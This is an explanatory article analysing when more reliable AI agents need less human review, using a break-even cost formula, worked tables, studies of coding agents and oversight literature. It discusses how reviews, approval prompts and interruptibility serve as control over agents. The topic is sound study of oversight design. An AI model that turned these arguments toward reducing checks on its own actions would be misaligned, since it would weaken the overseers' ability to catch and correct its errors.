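# When More Reliable AI Needs Less Human Review

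## What does it mean to review an AI's actions, and what is being claimed?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can run programs, change files and send messages as well as write text. People who give work to agents have to decide which of the agents' actions a human should check. One common answer is that the more an agent is allowed to do, the more closely someone should watch it. Another answer also takes the agent's error rate into account. On this view, a system that makes fewer mistakes than people at some task may need less checking than people do.

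Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, shows how review works in practice. A programmer types a request, such as to repair a failing test, and the agent reads the project, edits files and runs commands. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the agent stops before most actions that edit a file, run a command or reach the network, and the programmer approves or rejects the action. Manual mode used to be the default, but it prevents programmers from starting a large task and walking away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledged in March 2026. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the programmer's place. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

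Each yes or no at the prompt is a *review*, which means a check of one particular action or output, before or after it takes effect, by someone who can stop or correct it. A colleague who reads the agent's log the next morning but can't undo anything has not reviewed the agent's actions. A check by a program, as in auto mode, is an automated check, and "review" on its own means review by a person. *Oversight* is broader and covers all the ways people supervise an AI system, including setting limits, monitoring, auditing, and having the power to stop it.

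*Authority* is what a system may do without asking, including which actions it may take, how many, and how costly or irreversible they may be. An agent that may delete rows from a company's live customer database has far more authority than one confined to a single folder of draft code. *Reliability* is how dependably a system does a stated task correctly under stated conditions. The task and conditions have to be stated because an agent can be excellent at repairing tests in a small, tidy project and poor at moving a database. Authority and review overlap a little, because removing a permission prompt both removes a check and extends the agent's authority. They are still different, because a person can check work that the agent did without asking.

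### Four places to put a person

A Claude Code user can supervise the agent before, during and after its actions. Approval comes before an action. The Manual prompt is the most fine-grained form of approval. "Plan mode" is coarser, since the agent investigates and writes a proposal and, in most sessions, edits nothing until the programmer accepts it. In monitoring, the programmer watches the agent work and can interrupt it. Audit comes afterwards, and one setting suits it well because it allows file edits automatically and the programmer can read the changes later. The user can also set limits in advance, which need nobody's attention while the agent works. A "deny rule" blocks a given tool in every mode, and a sandbox, a walled-off environment, restricts what a running command can reach.

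The phrase "human in the loop" covers most of this range without distinguishing the roles within it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, lists a person who sets the goal, one who approves a plan, one who confirms a transaction, one who inspects the finished product and one who investigates an incident. The phrase fits all of them, but how much good they can do depends on when they are involved. The survey observes that if the agent asks only after taking an irreversible step, the person is only being notified and controls nothing.

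The argument about less review concerns checking particular actions, such as approving a command or reading a change. Someone can oppose human approval of individual commands and still want a strict sandbox, a monitored system and a working stop button. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a hospital example. A radiologist corrects an error in one AI-written report, a system designer watches for declining performance across many cases and retrains the model, and a compliance officer uses patient reports to order such retraining. All three oversee the AI in the wide sense, but only the radiologist's correction is a review.

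Not everyone uses the words this way. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, looked at how writers on management and on AI use "oversight" and "control", found widespread confusion between them, and proposed a division. Control acts before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and its work is to detect failures, to repair them, or to give people an incentive to avoid the next one. (Their name for the two together is "supervision", which is close to what Gaube and colleagues call oversight.)

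Under that division, a permission prompt is control and reading the day's changes in the evening is oversight, so review as defined above includes both. Removing the prompt lets a bad command run, while removing the evening reading means that a bad command that has already run stays undiscovered for longer. Manheim and Homewood give bank fraud as a case where checking afterwards can be enough, because banks sometimes catch a fraud in time to reverse the transaction. Checking afterwards is not enough for a deleted database with no backup, because the deletion can't be reversed.

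### An older worry about the human checker

Doubts about whether people can check machines go back well before AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed industrial process plants, with examples from flight decks, where designers had automated normal running and left operators to watch for trouble. Bainbridge observed that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor whether it is working. To do that, the operator has to know what correct behaviour would look like at each moment, which takes special training or displays. And where engineers can fully specify the decisions, the computer makes them faster, and on more variables, than a person can follow, so nobody can check them in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer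 because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear whose judgement should decide which results to accept, and Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

Bainbridge argued that automated plants still need skilled operators, because someone has to take over when the automation fails, usually when the plant is behaving strangely and the job is hardest. Skills fade when people do not use them, so the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a human, may need the greatest investment in training one. For failures too fast for any operator, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge thought they should not build the plant. People arguing about review tend to overlook the similar option of withholding the authority to take an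 action, rather than checking it or letting it through unchecked.

Engineers had meanwhile begun to treat automation as a matter of degree. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale, from a computer that gives no help to one that acts alone and ignores the human. The permission prompt is in the middle, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) applied the scale separately to each function, so that one system might be highly automated in gathering information and hardly at all in choosing what to do. They meant the model to help designers decide what to automate and how far. Their criteria included how reliable the automation was and how serious the consequences of its decisions would be, but they ranked both behind the effect on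 the human operator's own performance. The argument that more reliable AI needs less review relies on the same two criteria, and the paper may have been right to rank them second.

AI policy adopted the idea of a human in the loop but mostly dropped the idea that human involvement comes in degrees. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* finds the same premise, that the human stays in control, in the European Union's AI Act, in its data protection rules on fully automated decisions, and in company promises that a person reviews every output before a customer sees it. Manheim and Homewood find that the AI risk framework of the US standards institute NIST and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, use the term "human oversight" without a settled meaning. They object that a person whose job is to approve a decision the system has already determined adds only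 a veneer of oversight. Axios's *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* points out that the phrase also assumes humans decide better than AI does, which is sometimes untrue.

### From authority alone to authority and reliability

There are good reasons for the simple view that more authority calls for more review. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* notes that the autonomy that makes agents useful also leaves more room for them to misread what a user wanted. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, warns that agents act fast and across many systems at once, so a small mistake can cascade through a workflow.

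But the simple view leaves out how often the mistakes that start a cascade occur. Wider permissions make errors more harmful, which justifies more checking if the error rate stays the same, but not necessarily if it falls as permissions widen. Employers already reason this way about people. A new bookkeeper and one with ten clean years may have the same power to make payments, but few firms check their entries equally closely.

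The amended view, at its strongest, is that how much a person should check a system's actions depends on how often the system errs as well as how much harm its errors can do. A system that is more reliable than people at a task may therefore need less human review than people doing that task, even with the same authority. This view relies on a break-even error rate, below which reviewing an action prevents too little harm to justify the effort.

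A version of the amended view has reached official guidance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on managing agents that says "if agents demonstrate reliability, approval requirements can be relaxed". The report tells developers to decide this from performance data, and tells those who deploy agents to match human intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action. The same passage also supports relaxing approval because agents now take such long chains of actions that nobody could approve each one. These two reasons should be kept separate, because being unable to review every action is not evidence that review has become unnecessary.

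Anthropic's advice fits the amended view fairly well. When it made auto mode the default, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

### Less of what, exactly?

"Less review" can mean that people check a smaller share of an AI's actions (less review per action), that they do less reviewing work in total, or that no human can intervene at all. The total work depends on the share of actions checked, the number of actions and the time each check takes.

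Review per action can fall while the total amount of review rises. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and a programmer checks them all. The agent improves, so the programmer's employer decides that checking one action in ten is enough, and the agent is now so useful that the employer runs thirty of them. Together they take 6,000 actions a day, of which 600 are checked. Review per action has fallen by 90%, but the number of daily checks has tripled from 200 to 600. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the capacity to review code does not grow just because a fleet of agents can produce more of it. It cites a press report that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 proposed code changes a week, and notes that this figure does not show how deeply anyone reviewed them. *READY or Not* (2026), which sets out a way to evaluate company agents before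 deployment, accordingly reports an agent's reliability, oversight burden and running cost separately.

People can keep the ability to intervene even when both fall, and some evidence suggests that they do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions that share had passed 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's stretches of work among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. The data come from one product, used overwhelmingly for software, and not every interruption catches an error, since 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Still, these users had not simply stopped supervising when they stopped approving each action. The Singapore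 document makes "interruptibility" a separate principle, meaning that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so.

Conversely, an organisation can have a person review every action but leave that person unable to stop any of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes workflows in which the human reviewer sees too little, gets involved too late, or lacks the time to check or the authority to say no. Review per action in such a workflow is 100%, but the review is of very little use.

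### What the amended view has to establish

A human reviewer who misses most errors adds cost but little safety, however bad the agent is. Manheim and Homewood doubt that a person can meaningfully oversee AI-written changes to complex software in real time, because even the developers of such software often do not understand what a change will do. Permission prompts also lead to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop looking closely at what they approve. *READY or Not* sensibly treats the success rate of review as something to measure, or at least to state openly as an assumption.

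*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that no list could cover everything a flexible agent might do, and that most companies cannot afford to test long sequences of actions thoroughly. If so, an agent might be reliable enough to go unreviewed without anyone being able to know it. The paper concludes that humans must supervise agents while they run. This argument is the most direct objection to the amended view, and its premise about testing is strong. Its remedy is weaker, because it needs a person who can recognise an error as it happens, which Bainbridge's operator could not do.

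Review may serve purposes other than catching errors. Bainbridge expected people to remain in automated systems partly because the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component, and reducing the error rate does not remove that objection. Manheim and Homewood add that the law sometimes requires a human to be accountable for a decision, not just to take part in it.

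## How do reliability and authority together set the amount of review worth doing?

Every review has a cost, but it prevents harm only when the action was wrong and the reviewer notices. As errors get rarer, it takes more reviews to stop each one. Whether those reviews are still worth doing depends on how much harm the error would have caused, which depends on what the AI has the authority to do. The calculation that follows does not come from a published source, although several published rules are special cases of it.

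### The value of one review

Suppose an AI's action is wrong with probability p, its error rate, and a wrong action costs L. If nobody reviews the action, the expected loss is pL. (An expected loss is an average over many such actions, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1,000 counts as $1.)

Now add a reviewer whose time costs c for each action. If the action is wrong, the reviewer stops or corrects it with probability d, the catch rate, so on average review saves pdL. Reviewers also make mistakes of their own. The action is correct with probability 1 − p, and the reviewer then blocks or spoils it with probability f, the false alarm rate, at a cost of G each time. Taking both costs away from the saving leaves:

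Value of one review = pdL − (1 − p)fG − c

Review is worth doing when this number is positive. Setting it to zero and solving for p gives the break-even error rate:

Break-even error rate = (c + fG) / (dL + fG)

The top of the fraction is the average cost of reviewing a correct action, made up of the reviewer's time and the occasional false alarm. The bottom is how much more a review is worth, on average, when the action is wrong than when it is correct. If dL is smaller than c, the break-even rate is above 100%, so review is never worth doing, however often the AI is wrong.

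The more a wrong action costs, the lower an AI's error rate must be before review stops being worthwhile. As an invented example, suppose a review costs $2, and the reviewer catches half of all errors (real reviewers may do much better or worse) but blocks one correct action in 100, at a cost of $20. If a wrong action costs $1,000, review breaks even at an error rate of about 0.44% ($2.20 divided by $500.20). If a wrong action costs $1 million, the break-even rate is about 4.4 in a million. An AI that errs once in 1,000 actions can therefore skip review in the $1,000 case, where a review costs about $2.20 and saves 50 cents on average. In the million-dollar case, a review costs the same and saves $500 on average.

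With the same reviewer, the value of one review at other error rates and losses is:

| AI's error rate | Loss of $1,000 | Loss of $10,000 | Loss of $100,000 | Loss of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $2.80 | $47.80 | $497.80 | $4,997.80 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −$1.70 | $2.80 | $47.80 | $497.80 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −$2.15 | −$1.70 | $2.80 | $47.80 |

The $1,000 column supports the claim that a system more reliable than people may need less review. In that column, it is worth reviewing a person who errs once in 100 actions but not an AI that errs once in 1,000. But the formula does not include human performance. An AI that errs once in 200 actions is twice as reliable as that person, yet its error rate is still above the break-even rate. In the million-dollar column, every system in the table needs review.

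### Why the simple rule is all or nothing

Factories had a version of this rule long before AI agents. The statistician W. Edwards Deming compared the fraction of defective items with the cost of inspecting one item divided by the cost of letting a defective one through. A factory should inspect every item if the fraction is above this ratio and none if it is below, a criterion that Michel Baudin's blog (2017) calls a tipping point. The ratio is the break-even rate for a perfect inspector, since the formula reduces to c/L when d = 1 and f = 0. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the same test to answers that may contain a fault. If the chance of a fault is 30%, review is worth buying when it costs a fifth of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs two fifths.

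If all the actions are alike and their harms add up, as assumed here, every review has the same value. If one is worth doing, they all are, so checking only a sample isn't a good compromise for stopping errors. A sample is still useful for learning the error rate.

An automated check can follow such a rule fairly closely. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an AI model checked short financial briefs, some with planted errors, against company filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures in a brief (27 minutes) was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When told the rate was 2%, the model checked nothing about three times in four. At 5% it checked every figure about half the time, and at 10% or higher it always did. Because the model was given these time values in its prompt, the result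 is evidence about how developers can configure an automated check, but not about what people would do.

Some actions are usually riskier than others. Suppose an AI errs once in 1,000 actions overall, but half of its errors fall in an identifiable 1% of its work, such as jobs on an unfamiliar system. Within that 1% the error rate is 5%, and reviewing a $1,000 action is worth about $23. Elsewhere the rate is about 0.05%, and review costs more than it saves. The best policy is therefore to review all of that 1% and none of the rest. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents, and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits fields with different stakes and review costs.

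The group of outputs with the most errors is not always the best one to review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that checking an output that is very likely wrong can still be a poor use of a reviewer's time if the reviewer has no way to fix it. In the formula, this is a low d for that kind of action. The paper ranked outputs by how much a reviewer could achieve as well as by risk, and on its benchmark this left less residual exposure than ranking by risk alone. This result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which kinds of error people can fix, but the principle is sound, and organisations that send reviewers their "riskiest" cases could easily overlook it.

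Total harm may also grow faster than the number of unreviewed actions, because one unreviewed error can corrupt the actions that follow it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the harm per unreviewed action rise with the share of actions that nobody reviews. Reviewing only some actions can then be best. When the harm from an isolated unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the simple rule calls for no review, but under this model it is best to review about a fifth of actions. When the harm is four fifths of the cost, it is best to review almost all of them. The paper presents the model as conceptual and does not use data to estimate how fast errors spread, so the exact shares mean little. Still, the simple break-even rate seems to allow too little review where errors spread.

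The worked example treats a false alarm as a $20 nuisance, but a reviewer who changes a correct drug dose to a wrong one does as much damage as an AI that gets the dose wrong. If spoiling a correct action costs as much as an error (G = L), the break-even rate no longer shrinks towards zero as the stakes rise. It levels off at f/(d + f), about 2% with the example's reviewer, and below that rate review does more harm than good at any stakes. The document-recognition paper has a similar floor because it assumes that some probability of error remains after any review. If the AI's error rate is already below that probability, review cannot help. The case for less review can therefore extend to high-stakes actions, but only where reviewers are liable to turn a right action into a harmful one. A reviewer who can only pause an action and ask for a second opinion does far less damage when wrong.

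### How authority enters

Authority enters the formula partly through L, since an AI that is allowed to do more can usually cause larger losses. A tenfold rise in L cancels a tenfold fall in p, which is why the same values recur along the diagonals of the table. If an AI's error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 and its owner responds by letting it handle $100,000 actions instead of $10,000 ones, a review is worth $2.80 both before and after. Organisations tend to give more responsibility to systems that have performed well, so reliability and authority often rise together, and improving the AI may not reduce the amount of review worth doing.

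An unreliable system with very little authority can need less review than a highly reliable one with a lot of authority. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), points out that a higher failure rate may be acceptable where the potential harm is minor.

Reversibility also changes L, because the cost of an error is whatever remains after someone has tried to undo it. Suppose a bad action destroys $1 million of data, but a backup restores it 99% of the time at a cost of $1,000. The expected loss from an error is then about $11,000 (1% of $1 million, plus the usual restoration cost), and the break-even rate rises from 4.4 in a million to about 1 in 2,500. An AI that errs once in 1,000 actions would still need review, because the 1% of failed restorations account for most of the remaining loss. *Engineering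 Reliable Coding Agents* contrasts restarting a service, where a second restart can usually undo a bad one, with changing a system's credentials, where a mistake may lock out the people who would have to repair it.

The payments company Stripe limits the authority of its coding agents, called Minions, so that people don't have to review each action. The agents run without confirmation prompts on isolated machines that have no access to real user data or live services. According to Stripe's *Minions*, prompts are unnecessary because any mistake affects only one machine. A person then reviews the finished code before it joins the company's shared code. In the formula, L is tiny while the agent works and rises sharply when its code is about to be merged, which is when the human review takes place.

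### Long chains of actions

Authority also covers how many steps an AI may take before a person reviews its work. Even if errors are rare at each step, the chance of at least one error grows with the length of the task. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, and an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at another, the chance that all of 1,000 steps succeed is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that at 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps.

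This affects whether a person should review each step or the finished work. Suppose the 1,000-step task fails if any step is wrong, and a failure loses $1,000. Reviewing every step at $2 would cost $2,000, more than the $1,000 at stake. But the finished work is wrong about 63% of the time, so a $200 review that catches half of the failures would prevent about $316 in losses on average. Even when errors are too rare to justify checking any single step, a careful check at the end can be worthwhile, provided that the steps can still be undone then.

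The 37% figure is only a baseline, since agents can notice and repair their own errors, and errors may come in clusters. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked tasks in simulated business software. The models passed 93% of single tasks and 74% of the 20-task chains, excluding a few chains that no model passed. Success on these long chains was 33 percentage points higher than multiplying the single-task rates would predict. Part of the gap may come from the test's design, because later tasks did not depend on every earlier one, and a typical successful run needed only about 14 calls to the software. Even so, multiplying the success rates of separate steps can badly underestimate how often an agent completes a long chain.

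It can also miss how agents fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an early coding agent built on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent errors a useful null model but describes a bimodal pattern as more realistic, with some runs going well and others derailing completely. If one error makes others more likely, a review that catches the first is worth more than the formula suggests, because it also prevents the errors that would have followed.

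Nobody has settled whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, observed in 2025 that a constant risk per minute of (human-equivalent) work fitted the data on AI agents well, then concluded in 2026 that the risk probably declines. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the data could not support either conclusion, because they come from many different tasks. Mixing hard and easy tasks makes the risk appear to fall even if it is constant within each task. Running the same task repeatedly can distinguish a real decline from this effect. When deciding how much to review, it is safer to measure how often whole tasks fail than to calculate it from the failure rates of individual steps.

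### Why total review can rise as errors fall

A lower error rate makes people willing to delegate more. Suppose a company delegates 1,000 actions a month to an AI that errs once in 100 actions, so it expects ten errors a month. If the error rate then falls tenfold and the company responds by delegating 20,000 actions a month, it expects 20 errors, twice as many as before.

This rebound does not by itself make each review worthwhile again. If a wrong action costs $1,000, a review still costs more than it saves, and the company presumably gains something from the other 19,000 actions. But the people harmed by the errors, such as customers who receive wrong bills, may not share in that gain.

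Reviewers' total work can rebound too, as in the earlier example of thirty agents, even if the company follows the break-even rule exactly. At the old error rate, all 1,000 actions were worth reviewing. At the new rate, actions that could lose only $1,000 are no longer worth reviewing. But if one in twenty of the 20,000 actions could lose $1 million, the company still has 1,000 reviews to do each month, and each will probably take longer because it now covers a high-stakes action.

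The clearest evidence that AI can produce work faster than people can review it comes from programming, where a colleague normally reviews each proposed change, or "pull request", before it is added to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. By these figures, people were still reviewing about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before. The remaining reviews also became less thorough, and the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

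According to He and colleagues, the company routed work around its reviewers because the volume had outgrown them, not because it had measured a low error rate and decided it needed less review. The company's target also pushed output up, so the case shows a rebound in review work but not that better reliability caused it.

Stripe's engineers say that people review every one of the 1,300 or more agent-written pull requests the company merges each week. If we assume each review takes 15 minutes, 1,300 reviews would take 325 hours, the full working time of about eight engineers. Stripe calls developer attention one of its most constrained resources, but the high stakes explain why it continues to review every pull request, since InfoQ (2026) reports that the code supports more than $1 trillion in payments a year.

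Reid and colleagues propose treating reviewers' capacity as a limit on the agents. An organisation would set the largest load a reviewer can sustain and, if the agents exceeded it, slow them down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This is a sensible answer to the rebound because the organisation has to decide openly whether to buy more review or delegate less, instead of leaving tired reviewers to make that decision by skimming.

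### When the inputs to the formula are wrong

The formula needs a value for p, but usually nobody has a very good estimate. Underestimating the failure rate can lose far more than overestimating it. An unnecessary review in the worked example loses at most $2.20. But if people believe that a million-dollar action fails once in a million times and it really fails once in 1,000, each skipped review gives up almost $500. Lijo finds a milder asymmetry in a model where people choose how long to check. When errors are fairly common, overestimating the AI's reliability tenfold loses nearly five times as much as underestimating it tenfold.

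In the financial-brief experiment, Lijo told some of the AI reviewers that 3% of briefs contained an error when the true rate was 30%. These reviewers checked nothing in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5% of their final briefs contained a wrong figure. Reviewers who knew the true rate let no wrong figures through. Both groups applied the same rule correctly, but with different error rates.

Even an accurate p can go out of date. Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology in manufacturing, pointed out in 1985 that Deming's criterion assumes that the process is stable and that the factory monitors it continuously, so that no batch from a faulty period reaches the inspector. A new model version or an unfamiliar type of request can similarly disturb an AI's error rate. Papadakis also looked at several factories that were inspecting everything and aimed to improve the process until inspection could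 stop. In several cases the factory failed to do so over a long period, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

A reviewer who spends longer on a check finds more errors, so c and d rise together, and the practical question is often how many minutes to spend. In Lijo's model, if finding an existing error takes five minutes on average, each tenfold fall in the error rate removes about 11.5 minutes of worthwhile checking. Until the AI is good enough to need no checking, a better AI therefore makes the work faster but the results no more accurate, because a sensible reviewer checks less and so misses a larger share of the errors.

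Workload also affects how much review is worth doing. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers with other tasks waiting, where each minute spent on one draft delays the rest. Congestion therefore raises the cost of review, c, and with it the error risk at which review becomes worth doing. A company that employs too few reviewers raises its own c, and can then conclude from the formula that review is not worth doing, when hiring another reviewer might have cost less than the errors.

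The catch rate may be falling too, because of workload or because reviewers read less closely as errors become rare. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that reviewers of merged code changes wrote fewer comments per line from 2024 to mid-2026. Better code would also attract fewer comments, so the decline is only weak evidence of less careful review.

### Losses too large to average

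Averages are a good guide to small, frequent losses, because an organisation that takes thousands of $1,000 risks will pay roughly the expected amount, but they are misleading when a single loss would bankrupt it. For example, a small firm might use an AI that takes 10,000 actions a year, where an error in any one would cost $1 million and bankrupt the firm. If the AI errs once in a million actions, its error rate is below the break-even rate of 4.4 in a million, so review costs more on average than it saves. But without review, the firm has about a 1% chance of going bankrupt each year.

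The owners might prefer to cap the risk, say at 0.1% a year. A reviewer who catches half of all errors would lower it only to 0.5%. To meet the cap, the firm would have to catch 90% of errors or limit the AI to 1,000 of these actions a year. The amount of review needed now depends on the number of actions, which didn't matter under the break-even rule. With the same error rate and loss, an action may need no review if the AI takes it 1,000 times a year but a good deal of review if it takes it 10,000 times.

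An economist could reply that the firm used the wrong L, because bankruptcy costs the owners $1 million plus everything the firm would have earned afterwards. If that brings L to $10 million, the break-even rate falls to about 0.44 in a million, and review pays. This reply is right when someone can price the loss. It helps much less with deaths, or with damage to people who never agreed to the risk, because people dispute the price and the error rate is too small to know precisely. Multiplying a very uncertain small number by a very uncertain large one can justify almost any amount of review. A cap on the probability of disaster avoids having to price the loss, since people have to agree only on how high that probability may be.

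Caps have their own faults. A cap is set without weighing the burden of meeting it, so a very strict one could rule out useful work to prevent an unlikely harm. And if an organisation applies a cap to each AI system separately, the total risk can grow far beyond what it meant to accept as it adds systems.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends the simpler safeguard of always requiring human authorisation for irreversible, far-reaching actions, however well the system has done on routine work. This is reasonable if human approval catches most errors. In the small firm it catches only half, which leaves half of the risk in place, so the firm may do better to make such actions reversible or to deny the AI the authority to take them.

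## Is beating humans at the task enough to drop the review?

The break-even rule does not depend on how well people do the task themselves. If an AI makes fewer mistakes than a person, and the reviewer redoes the task and overrules the AI, review can only make the results worse. The popular argument for dropping review applies this conclusion to all human review, but it can be badly wrong when the reviewer works in some other way.

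### When the comparison with humans settles the matter

Suppose that the reviewer's time is free and that every error costs the same, whether the AI made it or the reviewer introduced it. The break-even error rate is then f/(d + f), the floor from the previous section. Put as odds (again, the derivation does not come from a published source), review lowers the number of errors only if:

p / (1 − p) > f / d

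After review, the error rate is p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f, the errors the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced.

A reviewer who catches half of all errors (d = 0.5) and spoils 2% of correct actions (f = 0.02) lowers the error rate from 10% to 6.8% if the AI errs in 10% of its actions, but raises it from 1% to about 2.5% if the AI errs in 1%. In the second case, 100 out of 10,000 actions are wrong. The reviewer fixes 50 of them but spoils 198 of the 9,900 that were right.

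Suppose the reviewer does the whole task again and replaces the AI's answer whenever theirs differs. Call the reviewer's error rate h. Assume there are only two possible answers, such as granting or refusing a loan, and that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the AI's. When the AI is wrong, the reviewer is right with probability 1 − h, so d = 1 − h. When the AI is right, the reviewer is wrong with probability h, so f = h. The condition becomes p/(1 − p) > h/(1 − h), which is true exactly when p > h, so review helps only if the AI errs more often than the reviewer.

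More simply, the final error rate is h whatever the AI did, because the final answer is always the human's. The conclusion therefore still holds if the errors are not independent or there are more than two possible answers, although d and f may then take other values. If an AI errs in 1% of cases and a person errs in 5%, this kind of review multiplies the errors by five and adds the cost of the person's time.

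### Checking is not the same as doing

Most reviewers read the work and look for errors rather than redoing it, and a person's skill at finding errors can differ greatly from their skill at the task. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number is hard, but multiplying them to check the answer is easy. Someone who can't build a booking website can still see that it displays the wrong date.

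Suppose a person gets 20% of tasks wrong (h), but as a reviewer catches half of the AI's errors (d) and spoils only one correct action in 1,000 (f). An AI with a 1% error rate (p) has one-twentieth of the person's error rate, yet the person's review lowers the AI's error rate to about 0.6%. Comparing p with h gives the wrong answer here because whether review helps depends on f/d, not on h.

The reviewer may also know something that the AI doesn't. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked people to use an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay different prices. No improvement in the agent's arithmetic would tell it where the family lived, whereas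 the user knows without having to think. (Knowing it was not enough, however. Only two of the twelve users noticed that the agent had made the assumption.)

### Independent errors and shared ones

A weaker human with no special knowledge can still improve a stronger AI's results if the two make mistakes on different cases. But the human can't do this by overruling the AI whenever they disagree. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the AI errs in 1% of cases and the human in 10%, independently. They will disagree in about 10.8% of cases, and the AI will be right in about 92% of those. If the human overrules the AI every time, the error rate will rise from 1% to 10%.

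But a disagreement between the AI and the reviewer is still useful as a warning. Both are wrong in only 0.1% of cases, so if a slower investigation can settle each disagreement correctly, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. This requires investigating about one case in nine.

Suppose instead that the human also gets 90% of the AI's wrong cases wrong, perhaps because the same ambiguous form misleads both. The human's overall error rate can still be 10%. But investigating disagreements now lowers the AI's error rate only from 1% to 0.9%, because the human agrees with the AI on most of its errors. So the two overall error rates, which are the only evidence the popular argument uses, cannot show whether a second opinion is worth getting.

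Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use a medical example to show how much a second, independent judgment can add. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the chance of disease is only 6.5%, because there are so many healthy people that most flags are false. After two independent flags, it is 83.1%. If the doctor and the AI are reading the same blurred scan, the second flag adds much less.

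Their model treats knowledge as a pool of separate cues. The human has seen some of these cues and the AI has seen some, and the overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's cues that the human has also seen. Seeing the AI's answer would never make a perfectly rational person do worse. But the human in the model has a bias called correlation neglect, which psychologists have found in experiments. People with this bias treat two opinions as independent even when they rest partly on the same evidence, so they count the shared evidence twice.

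With little overlap between the human and the AI, even a weak AI's advice helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI's advice makes the human's decisions worse, and only a stronger AI's advice improves them. With high overlap, the advice is never worth giving, and the best arrangement switches directly from the human alone to the AI alone as the AI improves. At every level of overlap, the AI alone eventually performs best unless people get better at using its advice.

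Amin and colleagues model an AI advising a person, whereas in review the person adds to what the AI has already concluded. The relevant share is then the fraction of the *reviewer's* cues that the AI already has. A doctor has nothing to add if the AI has all of the doctor's cues, even if those cues are only a small part of what the AI knows. In the model, this share rises as the AI improves, because the AI collects more of the cues within its reach. Eventually the doctor adds only cues the AI can't access, such as how tired the patient looked in the consulting room.

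Improvement can also remove the errors that people find easiest to spot. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested people on the false matches of commercial face recognition algorithms. Even untrained reviewers caught enough of them to reduce the errors significantly. But at the strictest setting, where the algorithm wrongly matches about one pair of strangers in 100,000, the reviewers' detection rate was less than half what it was at looser settings. Presumably two strangers whom a strict algorithm matches look alike to people as well. If this happens elsewhere, d falls as p falls, even if reviewers are as attentive as ever. A better AI then reduces the value of review both by making fewer errors and by leaving errors that reviewers are less likely to catch.

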